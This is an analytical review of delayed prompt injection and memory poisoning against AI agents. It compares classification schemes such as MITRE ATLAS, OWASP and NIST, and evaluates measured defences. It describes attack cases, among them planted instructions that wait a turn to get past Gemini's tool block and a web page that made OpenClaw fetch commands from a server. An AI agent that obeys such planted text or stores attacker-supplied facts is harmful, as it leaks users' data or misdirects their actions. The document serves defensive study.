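The definition is also so broad that, taken literally, it covers almost every indirect injection against an assistant, because a user normally has to do something before the assistant reads the text. The doctored CV, for example, has no effect until a recruiter asks the assistant for a score.

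MITRE probably meant something narrower. Its definition refers to another entry, *Activation Triggers*, which covers how attackers find out which events start an agent, such as an incoming email or a new document. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the agent entries, and one of Zenity's demonstrations fits this narrower reading. Its researchers built a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that ran whenever a customer's email arrived. They then emailed the agent and got it to send them private customer data. The attack required no action from an employee, but it also involved no delay, because the agent sent the data while handling the hostile email.

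An incoming email of this kind starts the agent. A condition in a stored sentence triggers the calendar rule, and the agent is already working on a request when the condition is met. An attacker has to find out what starts an agent, but can write any condition into a planted rule. The word "triggered" doesn't distinguish these situations.

### Related entries in ATLAS

ATLAS has separate entries for several parts of a delayed injection:

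| Entry | Number | Date created | Tactic | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | AML.T0051.002 | 4 November 2025 | Execution | An injection that a user action or event sets off |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | AML.T0094 | 4 November 2025 | Defense Evasion | Making instructions wait for a later event to avoid a safeguard |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 | 29 October 2025 | Initial Access, Persistence | Leaving text where an AI system will read it later |
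| Activation Triggers | AML.T0084.002 | 30 September 2025 | Discovery | Finding out what starts an agent |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | AML.T0080.000 | 30 September 2025 | Persistence | Changing what a model remembers in later chats |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | AML.T0080.001 | 30 September 2025 | Persistence | Changing a model's behaviour for the rest of a chat |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0081 | 30 September 2025 | Persistence, Defense Evasion | Changing an agent's settings or standing instructions |
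| RAG Poisoning | AML.T0070 | 12 March 2025 | Persistence | Adding hostile content to a document store that a model searches |

The dates come from the current data file and may not show when each entry first appeared. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists Triggered, Activation Triggers and context poisoning in a September 2025 release, so the November date is probably too late.

Some of these entries classify attacks differently from the researchers who study delay. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers text that waits in an email inbox, a shared document or a service desk. If a hostile support ticket sits unread for a month and an agent leaks a customer's data as soon as it opens the ticket, the month of waiting can count as persistence in ATLAS. Li and colleagues' definition classifies the same attack as immediate, because they measure the delay from when the agent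 reads the text.

Analysts can also disagree about whether an attack has entered a new session. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* and Li and colleagues both distinguish memory from the history of a conversation. But MITRE allows a chat thread to continue over several sessions, whereas Li and colleagues treat all interactions that share a conversation history as one session. Someone who returns to last week's chat therefore starts a new session in MITRE's sense but not in theirs.

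MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* comes closest to describing a delayed injection. It covers instructions that wait for a keyword or the next interaction "in order to evade detection or bypass controls". ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems, has a similar entry called *Delay Execution* for malware that waits for an automated analysis to time out before doing anything suspicious. A security test that ends after an agent's first interaction can miss a delayed injection for the same reason.

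This definition depends on the attacker's purpose, though. It fits Rehberger's attacks on Gemini because he used the delay to get around Google's temporary block on sensitive tools. The calendar rule may wait only because the attacker wants to read invitations, and the user has to create one first. An investigator who finds the rule in an agent's memory can see that it waits for a meeting, but may not be able to tell whether the attacker also wanted to avoid a safeguard.

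### How ATLAS labels real cases

ATLAS case studies break an attack into numbered steps and assign a technique to each. In at least three of them, the attack waits for a user's request, but no step is labeled Triggered.

Rehberger's 2024 attack on Gemini waited for the user's next request and then retrieved a private document. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a third-party copy of the case study on this attack, classifies the injection as Indirect and lists the delay as a separate step under Defense Evasion.

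In another example, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer planted instructions in OpenClaw through a web page. The page got OpenClaw to run a script that added the instructions to its future system prompts. When the user later greeted OpenClaw or asked about tasks, it fetched new commands from the researchers' server. MITRE labels the web page Indirect and the later use of the stored instructions Direct. "Direct" is an odd label for the later step, because the user sent an ordinary message and the attacker was not part of the conversation.

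The third is a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which a researcher published for OpenClaw users to show the danger of installing skills without reading them. The hostile text took effect when someone asked the question in the skill's name. MITRE also labels this injection Indirect.

Anyone who searched ATLAS for triggered injections would miss all three. The older labels are also applied inconsistently. In a case about control panels that OpenClaw users had left exposed to the internet, a researcher typed prompts directly into one of the panels, but ATLAS labels that step Indirect. Such labels are easy to correct, and MITRE revises its data often, but until they are corrected, a count of the labels partly reflects who assigned them.

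### Stages, outcomes and other ways to sort attacks

Brodt and colleagues describe a promptware kill chain with seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement (spreading to other systems or users) and actions on the objective. They treat delayed tool invocation as a way to evade safeguards during initial access, and poisoned memory as persistence. They divide persistence into retrieval-dependent and retrieval-independent kinds.

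The kill chain has no separate stage for the trigger. A planted rule that nobody has triggered and one that has already leaked an invitation can both have reached persistence, and they differ only in whether the attacker also achieved their objective. *AgentKillChain* (2026), a self-published benchmark, adds an activation stage, in which a later, harmless-looking task triggers the stored text. The benchmark includes 1,800 scored evaluations, which measure how models behave in its scenarios but don't test whether its stages are the best way to divide an attack.

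Nassi and colleagues sort their calendar-invitation attacks into five classes according to what the attack affects:

- *Short-term context poisoning* changes the assistant's behaviour in the current conversation.
- *Permanent memory poisoning* changes what it remembers in later ones.
- *Tool misuse* makes it misuse a tool, for example by deleting a calendar event.
- *Automatic agent invocation* starts another agent, such as the one that controls the windows.
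- *Automatic app invocation* opens an app on the phone, such as Zoom.

The five classes would help someone decide what to protect, but they don't separate attacks that wait from attacks that act immediately. In the demonstrations, a planted instruction waited for the user's reply before deleting an event, opening the windows or joining a Zoom call, so the same method appears in three of the five classes.

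Li and colleagues classify delayed injections by what the attacker plants (an instruction or a false fact) and where it is stored (conversation history, memory or skills). Their scheme is more useful for studying delay than the others because they designed it only for delayed attacks. It doesn't cover immediate injections or record whether the text came from an email, a web page or a document.

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) lists risks for developers. Its category ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers lasting corruption of what an agent stores or relies on. ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers an attacker redirecting the agent's goals or decisions. A delayed injection can fall under both, since the planted text corrupts the agent's memory in one session and redirects the agent in a later one.

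*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, is broader and covers attacks on many kinds of AI, including image classifiers. It separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on a model in use. For indirect prompt injection, the categories depend on whether the attacker wants to disrupt the system, corrupt its output or obtain private information. None of these categories is specific to delayed attacks. The term "poisoning" can also mislead, because NIST mainly uses it for attacks on training, while memory poisoning doesn't change the model's weights.

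*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection* (Atta et al., 2025) proposes a separate class for attacks that hide encoded, delayed and conditionally triggered text in an agent's memory, its searchable database or the output of its tools. It is the only scheme in the group that treats delay combined with a trigger as a class of vulnerability. But its definition includes features that a delayed attack doesn't need. For example, the calendar rule is an ordinary sentence, with no encoding to disguise it, such as conversion to another format.

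### One attack under every scheme

The February 2025 attack on Gemini's memory is a useful comparison because it involved two kinds of delay. An instruction in a document stayed in the conversation and took effect only when the user replied, and Gemini then saved false facts that remained for later conversations. The labels below are inferences from each scheme's definitions, and another analyst might reasonably choose different ones.

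| Scheme | Label for the attack | What the label keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Indirect | The text came from a document | The wait and the saved facts |
| ATLAS | Triggered | The user's reply set it off | The document and whether there was any delay |
| ATLAS | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | The delay got past a safeguard | The saved facts |
| ATLAS | Context Poisoning: Memory | The false facts last into later chats | How the attack got past the safeguard |
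| Promptware kill chain | Evasion during initial access, then persistence | The order of events | The user's reply as a separate step |
| Nassi and colleagues' classes | Permanent memory poisoning | The lasting effect | The delay and the trigger |
| Sleeper Attack axes | An instruction in conversation history, then a false fact in memory | What waited, and where | The document and the safeguard |
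| OWASP | Memory and Context Poisoning | The corrupted memory | The trigger |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection that corrupts output | The source and the kind of damage | The memory, delay and trigger |
| Logic-layer prompt control injection | Partial match | The delay and the condition | The text was not encoded, and the label doesn't separate the two waits |

The attack on Gemini needs two entries on the Sleeper Attack axes because its first part creates the conditions for the second. The number of interactions between planting and harm, k, also depends on what counts as the attacker's goal. If the goal is to change Gemini's memory, the attack succeeds on the next message, so k is 1. If the goal is to make Gemini answer wrongly using a false fact, k could be 2 or 200.

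To decide whether the attack's persistence depends on retrieval, as the kill chain requires, an analyst has to know how Gemini loads saved facts. Google can change this, which could move the attack from one subtype to the other even if the attacker's text stays the same.

None of these labels alone records where the text came from, what it waited for, what Gemini saved and what the delay achieved. The four ATLAS labels together come close, and a case study with numbered steps would also preserve the order. The problem with ATLAS is therefore less serious than its three types of prompt injection suggest, if analysts use all the labels that apply. In its case study of the earlier Gemini attack, for example, the steps show the delay even without the Triggered label.

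### A class, an attribute or a stage?

Schneider, in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, argues that memory poisoning is more than a variant of prompt injection. His example is an agent that stores email summaries for several weeks without recording where each one came from. If the agent starts behaving strangely, its owner may never find out which email caused it. He concludes that the delay between the hostile text and its effect requires a fundamentally different defence.

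This is a strong argument for treating stored text differently from text that an agent reads and then discards, but a weaker one for making delayed injection a separate class, because the difficulty in Schneider's example comes mainly from the missing record of sources. An instruction that waits one turn in a conversation is also delayed, but an investigator can find the hostile email it came from by scrolling up.

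The attacker's text alone doesn't determine whether an injection is delayed, because the same text can take effect immediately in one agent and later in another. Classifying an agent's runs instead of the text avoids this problem, but attackers, filters and testers all have to work with the text before anyone knows how a run will go.

Treating delay as an attribute handles this more easily. An analyst can record how the text arrived, whether it was an instruction or a false fact, where it was stored, what triggered it and what harm followed. "Delayed" then describes one part of an incident, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between "indirect" and "triggered". Li and colleagues' two axes already cover some of these attributes.

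Attributes also allow other descriptions of the same attack. In his 2024 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger describes unwanted tool calls as a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Gemini has permission to read the user's documents, and the sender of a hostile email doesn't. This difference in permissions explains why the attack is harmful whether Gemini obeys the email immediately or a turn later, so the description is independent of the delay.

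The main drawback is that someone has to fill in every field, and incident reports often lack the information. For example, nobody knew how the hostile AGENTS.md file reached the Downloads folder of Forever Security's customer. An analyst can leave the field for how the file arrived blank and still record that it contained instructions for a coding agent. A scheme that sorts attacks only by how they arrive could not classify this one.

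A sequence of stages is better for explaining how a particular attack worked. Each stage has to succeed, so each is a chance to stop the attack, like the factors in the formula for P(harm). But some attacks repeat or skip stages, so a fixed list doesn't fit them well. In HiddenLayer's attack, OpenClaw followed hostile text twice, first to run the script and later to fetch commands, with persistence in between. An instruction that opens the windows after the user says "thanks" doesn't need to persist into a new session. ATLAS's case studies avoid this problem by allowing a tactic to appear more than once and omitting those the attacker didn't need.

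A taxonomy can combine stages and attributes by listing the steps of each incident and assigning a few attributes to each step. There is less reason to make delayed injection a separate class. The term is still a convenient name for a research topic, and using it that way doesn't imply that delayed injections are a different kind of attack.

### How the choice changes incident counts

Five ATLAS case studies show how much the count depends on the definition. In the table, "waits for a chosen event" means the attack relies on an event the attacker selected or learned about, such as a greeting or an incoming email.

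| Case | Harm in a later interaction than the reading | Waits for a chosen event | Agent keeps the text after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio customer service agent | no | yes | no |
| Gemini delayed tool call, 2024 | yes | yes | no |
| False memories in ChatGPT, 2024 | yes | no | yes |
| "What Would Elon Do?" skill | no | yes | yes |
| OpenClaw taking commands from a server | yes | yes | yes |
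| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Three of the five cases are delayed and three are persistent, but only two are both. Only the last case is delayed, persistent and triggered. Four cases count as triggered, or all five if the term includes any user action, because the ChatGPT attack needed the user to refer to a shared document. These cases illustrate the definitions and are not a representative sample.

The skill is a borderline case. The user installed it earlier, so its hostile instructions were already on the computer, but the agent did not read them until someone asked the question. The harm followed in that same interaction, so the attack counts as immediate by Li and colleagues' definition, although the user would probably describe it as having been dormant on their machine.

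Counts also depend on whether a case is classified as an exercise or an incident. ATLAS lists all five cases as exercises because researchers carried them out. But 16 users downloaded and ran the "What Would Elon Do?" skill within eight hours of its publication. They were members of the public who hadn't agreed to a test, although the researcher only warned them and did them no harm.

ATLAS also grades the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, where "realised" means that attackers have used it in practice. Its July 2026 data grades memory poisoning as demonstrated. The marketing prompts that Microsoft found in real companies' links seem to justify a higher grade. MITRE might reply that a marketing prompt is not an attack, or that Microsoft didn't show that any of the prompts worked. Either reply would be defensible, but the grade depends on such judgements, which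 matters to anyone using it to decide whether the threat is real.

### How it changes tests and defences

Security teams often use a taxonomy as a checklist. A team that ran one test for each type of prompt injection in ATLAS might test Triggered by sending a hostile email to an agent that monitors an inbox. If the agent ignored the email, the team could mark all three types as covered without checking the agent's memory or sending a second request.

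False facts are even easier for a tester to leave out, because the term "prompt injection" suggests an instruction. A tester who plants only instructions omits the kind of delayed attack that succeeded more often in Li and colleagues' tests.

A checklist based on attributes makes such gaps easier to see. The injected text can arrive directly or indirectly, contain an instruction or a false fact, and wait in conversation history, memory or skills. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, or eight for an agent without skills. A team could run at least one test for each combination and explain any it skips. Some combinations matter more than others, and the 12 tests would still cover only a few of the possible triggers.

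The classification also affects which defences a team finds. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, connects attacks to defences through *digital artifacts*, the things an attack touches and a defence can examine, such as files, emails or network traffic. *Triggered*, the D3FEND page for triggered injection, lists no artifacts, so a team that looks up the attack there will find no defences linked to it.

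This gap extends beyond triggered attacks. MITRE's *Indirect* and its parent technique's page, *LLM Prompt Injection*, list no D3FEND artifacts either, and nor do the pages for delayed execution, prompt infiltration and activation triggers. Each page has a request for readers to contribute the missing information, so the gaps show only that nobody has connected the two catalogues at these points, and defences may still exist.

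ATLAS lists mitigations, but which ones a team finds depends on the entry it consults. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the data, the entry for Triggered lists logging an AI system's activity as a mitigation, while the pages for delayed execution and prompt infiltration show none. The Gemini memory attack fits both Triggered and delayed execution, so one team could look it up and find logging while another finds no mitigations, even though logging would help both.

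A label can also lead a company to put a defence in the wrong place. Google originally blocked Gemini's sensitive tools for one turn, which was a sensible response to an immediate indirect injection. An engineer with "indirect injection" on a list of threats could conclude from the block that Google had dealt with that threat. An entry for delayed execution would have prompted the engineer to ask about the next turn as well. MITRE added its entry almost two years after Rehberger reported the technique to Google.

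## Which defences reduce the risk, and by how much?

Some defences stop every delayed injection in their developers' own tests, while others barely make a difference. The most effective ones record where each memory came from and use ordinary software to block important actions that depend on an untrusted source. Telling the model to be careful is much easier, but how well this works depends on the model and how hard the attacker tries. Even the strongest defences against harmful actions do little about a false memory that only biases the agent's advice.

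### Telling the model not to save a stranger's text

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only what the model reads:

- *Plain hardening* adds rules to the developer's standing instructions against saving memories at the request of outside content.
- *Optimised hardening* uses GEPA, a method that repeatedly refines those rules against attacks designed to evade them.
- *Spotlighting* puts markers around outside content and gives the model a strict reminder not to form memories from it.
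- The *combined* defence uses plain hardening and marks outside content.

The researchers tested each defence against their original attack, then against an adaptive version. They developed the adaptive version by repeating their automated search for effective wording, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table shows the percentage of false memories about the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances that each model stored when it wrote its own memories. The arrows run from the original attack to the adaptive one.

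| Model | No defence | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0.0 → 2.6 | 69.6 → 84.0 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 | 68.2 → 56.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
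| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Plain hardening gave four of the six models very little protection, although it completely stopped the attack on Gemini. With optimised hardening, no model stored more than 6.2% of the false memories in the original attack. But once the attacker adapted, Kimi stored 64.6% and DeepSeek stored 25.2% (the paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek).

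The best defence also varied by model. Spotlighting kept Kimi's rate below 5% against both attacks, but GPT-5.4 still stored most of the false memories under the same defence. If a developer tried all four defences and chose the best one for each model, both rates would be under 4% for every model except DeepSeek.

A determined attacker might succeed more often than in these tests, because the adaptive attack didn't always find the most effective wording. With plain hardening, Claude Sonnet stored 21.0% of the false memories under the original attack but only 6.6% under the adaptive one.

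Preventing storage lowers the chance of harm at every later step. Kimi stored 81.0% of memories meant to change an agent's actions with no defence, 2.5% with optimised hardening and 37.5% once the attacker adapted. Multiplying these by Kimi's rates of recall (95%) and use (82%) for related requests gives rough overall attack success rates of 63%, 2% and 29%. This assumes that memories that get past the defence are as likely to be recalled and used as the others.

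With either kind of hardening, the models could still save memories when users directly asked them to. But users may also want an assistant to remember something from a document, such as a delivery address in an email, and a strict rule against saving outside content could prevent that.

Pulipaka and colleagues also had a separate model scan each document and remove the planted text before the assistant read it. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the text. Activation probes, which detect the attack from the model's internal activations, reached an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents, although a detector with that score can still miss many attacks. Developers who rent a model from another company usually can't see those activations, so they usually can't use probes. Probes trained on one model performed close to chance on another unless the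 researchers first aligned the models' internal representations, which raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

### Checking text and memories before the agent saves them

Li and colleagues compared three defences on four models, with 450 attacks per model. The first added instructions about reliability to the agent's prompt. The second used Llama Guard to check tool results and mark unsafe content as untrusted. The third used a small safety model, AgentDoG1.5-4B, to check tool results and proposed changes to memory or skills, and blocked changes that looked unsafe. The table gives the attack success rates.

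| Model | No defence | Instructions | Check on tool results | Check on tool results and writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.4% | 18.0% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 36.9% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.3% | 20.2% | 16.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.7% | 13.3% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| All four | 31.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 16.4% |

Checking writes as well as tool results roughly halved the attacks' overall success rate, to 16.4%, which is still high for attacks that can make payments or leak private data. In a third of the attacks, the hostile text was stored in the conversation history. The software adds everything to that history automatically, so the defence had no proposed write to block and had to detect the text when the tool returned it.

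Dash and colleagues argue that defences should act when the agent writes to memory, because a false fact may contain no command for an input filter to find. Their simplest recommendation is a narrow policy on what the agent may save. A shopping assistant, for example, might save clothing sizes but never bank details. HERMES stored many more false facts than OpenClaw, possibly because its policy was more permissive, which suggests that a narrow policy would help.

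Another proposal comes from Forcepoint, a company that sells security for AI agents. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan suggests storing each memory with its source, a record of whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. A phrase such as "from now on" adds 30 points to the score, as does a contact or web domain new to the organisation. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and a change to a sensitive subject such as banking adds 20. The system can reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it or ask the user about it.

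Faizan's only test is a short simulation with one planted web page about a fake travel company. The simulated agent recommends the company when the defence is off and refuses to when it is on. The simulation uses simpler rules than the full proposal. Each memory the user hasn't confirmed starts with 25 points, each of four kinds of suspicious wording adds 25 more, and the agent rejects anything that scores 50 or above. The harmless note "the user's emergency contact is her sister" would score 75, because "emergency" and "contact" both count as suspicious. A false bank account number with no such words would score only 25 and get through. The full proposal would add points for banking details, but nobody has published a measurement of how many attacks it stops.

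Defences that score memories need a threshold for deciding which ones to reject. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested trust scores on agents that handle health records, and found that a badly chosen threshold either rejected every entry or missed subtle attacks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) measured the trade-off between blocking attacks and allowing legitimate actions by having three models rate memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. The strictest threshold blocked every attack but also every legitimate action. When the threshold allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of attacks succeeded. When it limited successful attacks to 3.7%, only a third of legitimate actions were allowed. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, but the scores for the two groups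 clearly overlapped.

### What the checks cost when nobody is attacking

Most of an agent's conversations contain no attack, so a defence's drawbacks depend mainly on how it handles harmless text. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured this for four simple defences by running them on long, harmless conversations and then asking the agent questions about what had been said. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and stored its memories in Mem0.

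| Defence | When it acts | Share of harmless items blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known injection phrases | before saving | 0% | 0% |
| Block text that didn't come from the user | before saving | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a model whether each message is suspicious | before saving | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Ask a model whether to trust each recalled memory | after recall | 2.2% | 3.0% |

None of the four defences measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, but the study was too small to detect a loss of one or two percentage points. The zeros for the check on sources are also uninformative, because the software treated every message as the user's. This defence would have much more to block in an agent that reads emails and web pages.

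The check after recall withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. It judged the same memories repeatedly, without seeing the question or the conversation they came from. Bhowmik had 50 of the withheld memories reviewed by hand, and only two contained anything that justified withholding them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those 26 cases. A company that monitored only accuracy could therefore miss how many memories were being withheld. Showing the model the question and the original message might reduce these mistakes, but would use more tokens.

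The study included no attacks, so it can't show which defence is worth its cost.

### Do trust labels survive in memory?

Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, tracks where data came from, so it does not have to recognise an attack as content checks do. Software labels each piece of data, keeps the label when a program copies or combines the data, and checks it before any sensitive operation. If text from a web page is labelled "untrusted", the software can refuse to let it determine who receives a payment, however harmless the text looks.

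CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply this idea to agents. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL uses one model to plan the work from the user's request and another, with no access to tools, to read untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, tracks the source of each value and checks it against security policies before every tool call. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), FIDES attaches labels for secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces them while the agent runs.

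CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of the ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL requires developers to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because its planning model writes the program to process that output before seeing it. AgentDojo tests a single request at a time, so CaMeL's results there don't show what happens when an agent saves a memory and uses it later.

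Labels are easily lost when a model summarises what it has read, because the summary is new text that carries none of them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists making labels survive paraphrasing as an open research problem. Ouyang and Hou (2026) write in *MemLineage* that FIDES does not preserve its labels when a model turns what it has read into a new memory.

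*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a memory system can make an attack more persuasive by saving an attacker's text as if it came from the user. In the paper's example, a web page tells the agent to resume a particular workflow whenever it sets up a monitor, and the memory system saves this as the user's own workflow. In one set of tests, with Qwen2.5-3B writing the memories, 99% of the planted texts looked like the user's history or an approved procedure once saved, but the attack succeeded only 8.3% of the time.

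Their solution is to keep the source outside the text, in a record that the model can't edit. For each claim *q* in a memory, the software applies the rule

auth(q) ≤ min{auth(o) : o supports q},

where *o* is something the agent read or was told, and auth is its level of authority. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A summary can therefore never give a claim more authority than its least trusted source had. The software also gives each action a risk level. Agents can use external information to look things up, but sending, buying or deleting anything requires a claim that the user has confirmed.

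In the calendar example, the agent may save "the user invites this account to meetings" as if it were a preference, but the software's record still shows that the account came from a web page. Sending an invitation affects someone outside the conversation, so the software asks the user first. The same rule covers a false fact, such as a bank account number from a hostile invoice, because the software checks the values in the tool call.

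With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, this defence reduced the success rate of 30 attacks from 93% to zero and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. Noting the source in the memory text, without software to enforce it, did not help when Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories. With these notes, 97% of attacks succeeded, compared with 87% for ordinary memories. These are small, older models, and a stronger one might follow the notes more reliably. The software check should depend less on the model, because it does not rely on the model to judge whether an action is safe.

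The check depends on correct records. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source labels, no attack succeeded, but the agent could complete only 81.4% of legitimate actions because the software treated missing labels as untrusted. Forged labels were worse for security. When 10% of the records wrongly showed that the user had confirmed something, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When the software understated the risk of 10% of actions, 11.2% succeeded.

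Louck tested a similar design on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The design lets an agent act on a value from untrusted memory only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the action. The next table compares this design with four alternatives. "Disguised" attacks hide where the text came from by having the agent summarise it, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several copies that seem to confirm one another. The last column covers legitimate actions that depend on an unconfirmed value from an untrusted source.

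| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the memory's content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing which memories it came from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels that last for one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Permanent source labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row tests Louck's stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES, not the systems themselves. The stand-in assumes that anything in memory is trustworthy, so it could not do better than an undefended agent. Its result shows what could happen if a developer added memory to a single-session design without extending the design's labels to the memory.

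The zeros in the last row also follow largely from the design. The software blocks every unconfirmed action based on untrusted memory, and the tests assume that the source labels are correct. A real product would sometimes mislabel sources, for example when an attacker takes over a tool that the software trusts. Louck, who designed both the defence and the benchmark, presents correct labelling as a condition of the guarantee.

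However, labels can survive in an existing memory product. Louck connected the defence to Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, and kept the labels in a separate record. Attack success fell from 50.0% to zero over 96 runs, and the agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the defence. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) also report that labels designed to last in memory blocked 97% of cross-session attacks.

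Ouyang and Hou take a slightly different approach, recording how strongly each new memory depends on earlier ones. A memory inherits an "untrusted" label through any chain of links whose strengths all exceed a threshold. This can fail after several rewrites. In one of their test conditions, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a strength of

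0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the label would survive four rewrites and disappear at the fifth. A lower threshold would keep it longer but could also block more memories that have little to do with the attacker's text. Most of the experiments use fixed, simulated behaviour instead of a live model. In a small test with a real model and six banking attacks, the defence reduced the number of successful attacks from six to none, but the researchers had first deliberately made the agent vulnerable. Under AgentDojo's normal attack, the undefended agent failed only once.

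A cautious system can also label too much as untrusted. If a summary contains nine facts from the user and one from a web page, labelling the whole summary as untrusted would stop the agent from acting on the user's own facts. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labelling each memory item separately, according to the passages that support it. This would keep more of the memory usable, but the software would have to work out which passages support each item, and a mistake could lead the agent to trust an attacker's claim as if it came from the user.

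These checks on actions don't stop an agent from giving biased advice. Louck reports that false memories continued to influence answers under every defence tested, including the strongest, because the software intervenes only when the agent tries to do something important. The marketing prompts that Microsoft found would therefore still work if an assistant saved them, since they only have to change a recommendation. An assistant could show the source beside the recommendation, but that would help only if the user read it and took it into account.

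### Asking the user before an important action

Most designs that restrict untrusted memory let the user override the restriction, which keeps the agent useful. When Louck removed the ways of authorising actions based on outside information, task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

The approval has to be recent and specific. If a user says "yes" to one payment and the software treats that as permission for the rest of the session, planted text could trigger another payment under the same permission. Louck's design limits each approval to one use with one tool, one recipient and one amount. If the recipient changes between approval and payment, the software cancels the approval.

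Asking the user to confirm an action works well when planted text makes the agent do something the user never requested, such as sharing a private code repository during a search for coffee shops. It works much less well against a planted false fact, because the user did request the action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier £2,400 using saved bank details, and a hostile document has replaced the supplier's account number with the attacker's. The confirmation message shows £2,400 going to an account ending in 4471. The user expected a payment of that size to that supplier and probably doesn't know the account number by heart, so they approve it. Tying the approval to the account guarantees only that the money goes to the account shown, which is the attacker's. Similarly, a user who wanted to delete a discontinued product might approve deleting the wrong one if the message showed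 only its product number.

A better confirmation would include information that the attacker couldn't have planted. The online shop's own database could supply the product's name and a photograph. For the payment, the software could warn that the account differs from the one the user paid last month and that the new number came from an emailed document. Louck's requirement for two independent trusted sources serves a similar purpose. The sources could be a company's supplier register and the bank, but not two copies of the same web page.

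This approach can require many approvals from the user. Under Louck's default setting, the user must approve any address that only one trusted source can confirm. Requiring three sources would add protection if an attacker controlled one or two of them, but it would also interrupt more legitimate actions. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how frequent confirmations affect users' attention, and they exclude attacks that trick the user into a genuine approval. Their zero attack success rate therefore doesn't cover users who approve requests without checking them.

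### Cleaning up after an attack

Closing a conversation clears its history but leaves memories, skills and settings files in place, so the agent's owner has to find and remove whatever the agent saved.

The easiest step is to open the assistant's memory settings and read the entries. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* recommends this but acknowledges that many users never look. Some products help by announcing each new memory, as Gemini did in Rehberger's test. But a planted entry can read exactly like a real preference, so a user may need to see its source and date to tell the difference.

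Companies may also misidentify the cause of a failure. Ahad and colleagues found that an attack through memory can look identical to a fault in the model. In all 64 failures they documented, the diagnostic system confidently identified the model as the cause. A company that responded by replacing the model would leave the hostile memory in place.

An owner who identifies the attack can restore an earlier copy of the whole memory. For example, if an agent read a hostile page on 3 May and the owner noticed the problem on 24 May, restoring the copy from 2 May would remove the planted entry and everything the agent later derived from it, but also three weeks of genuine memories. If the system kept copies for only 14 days, no clean copy would remain. An attacker could exploit this limit by choosing a trigger unlikely to occur for a month.

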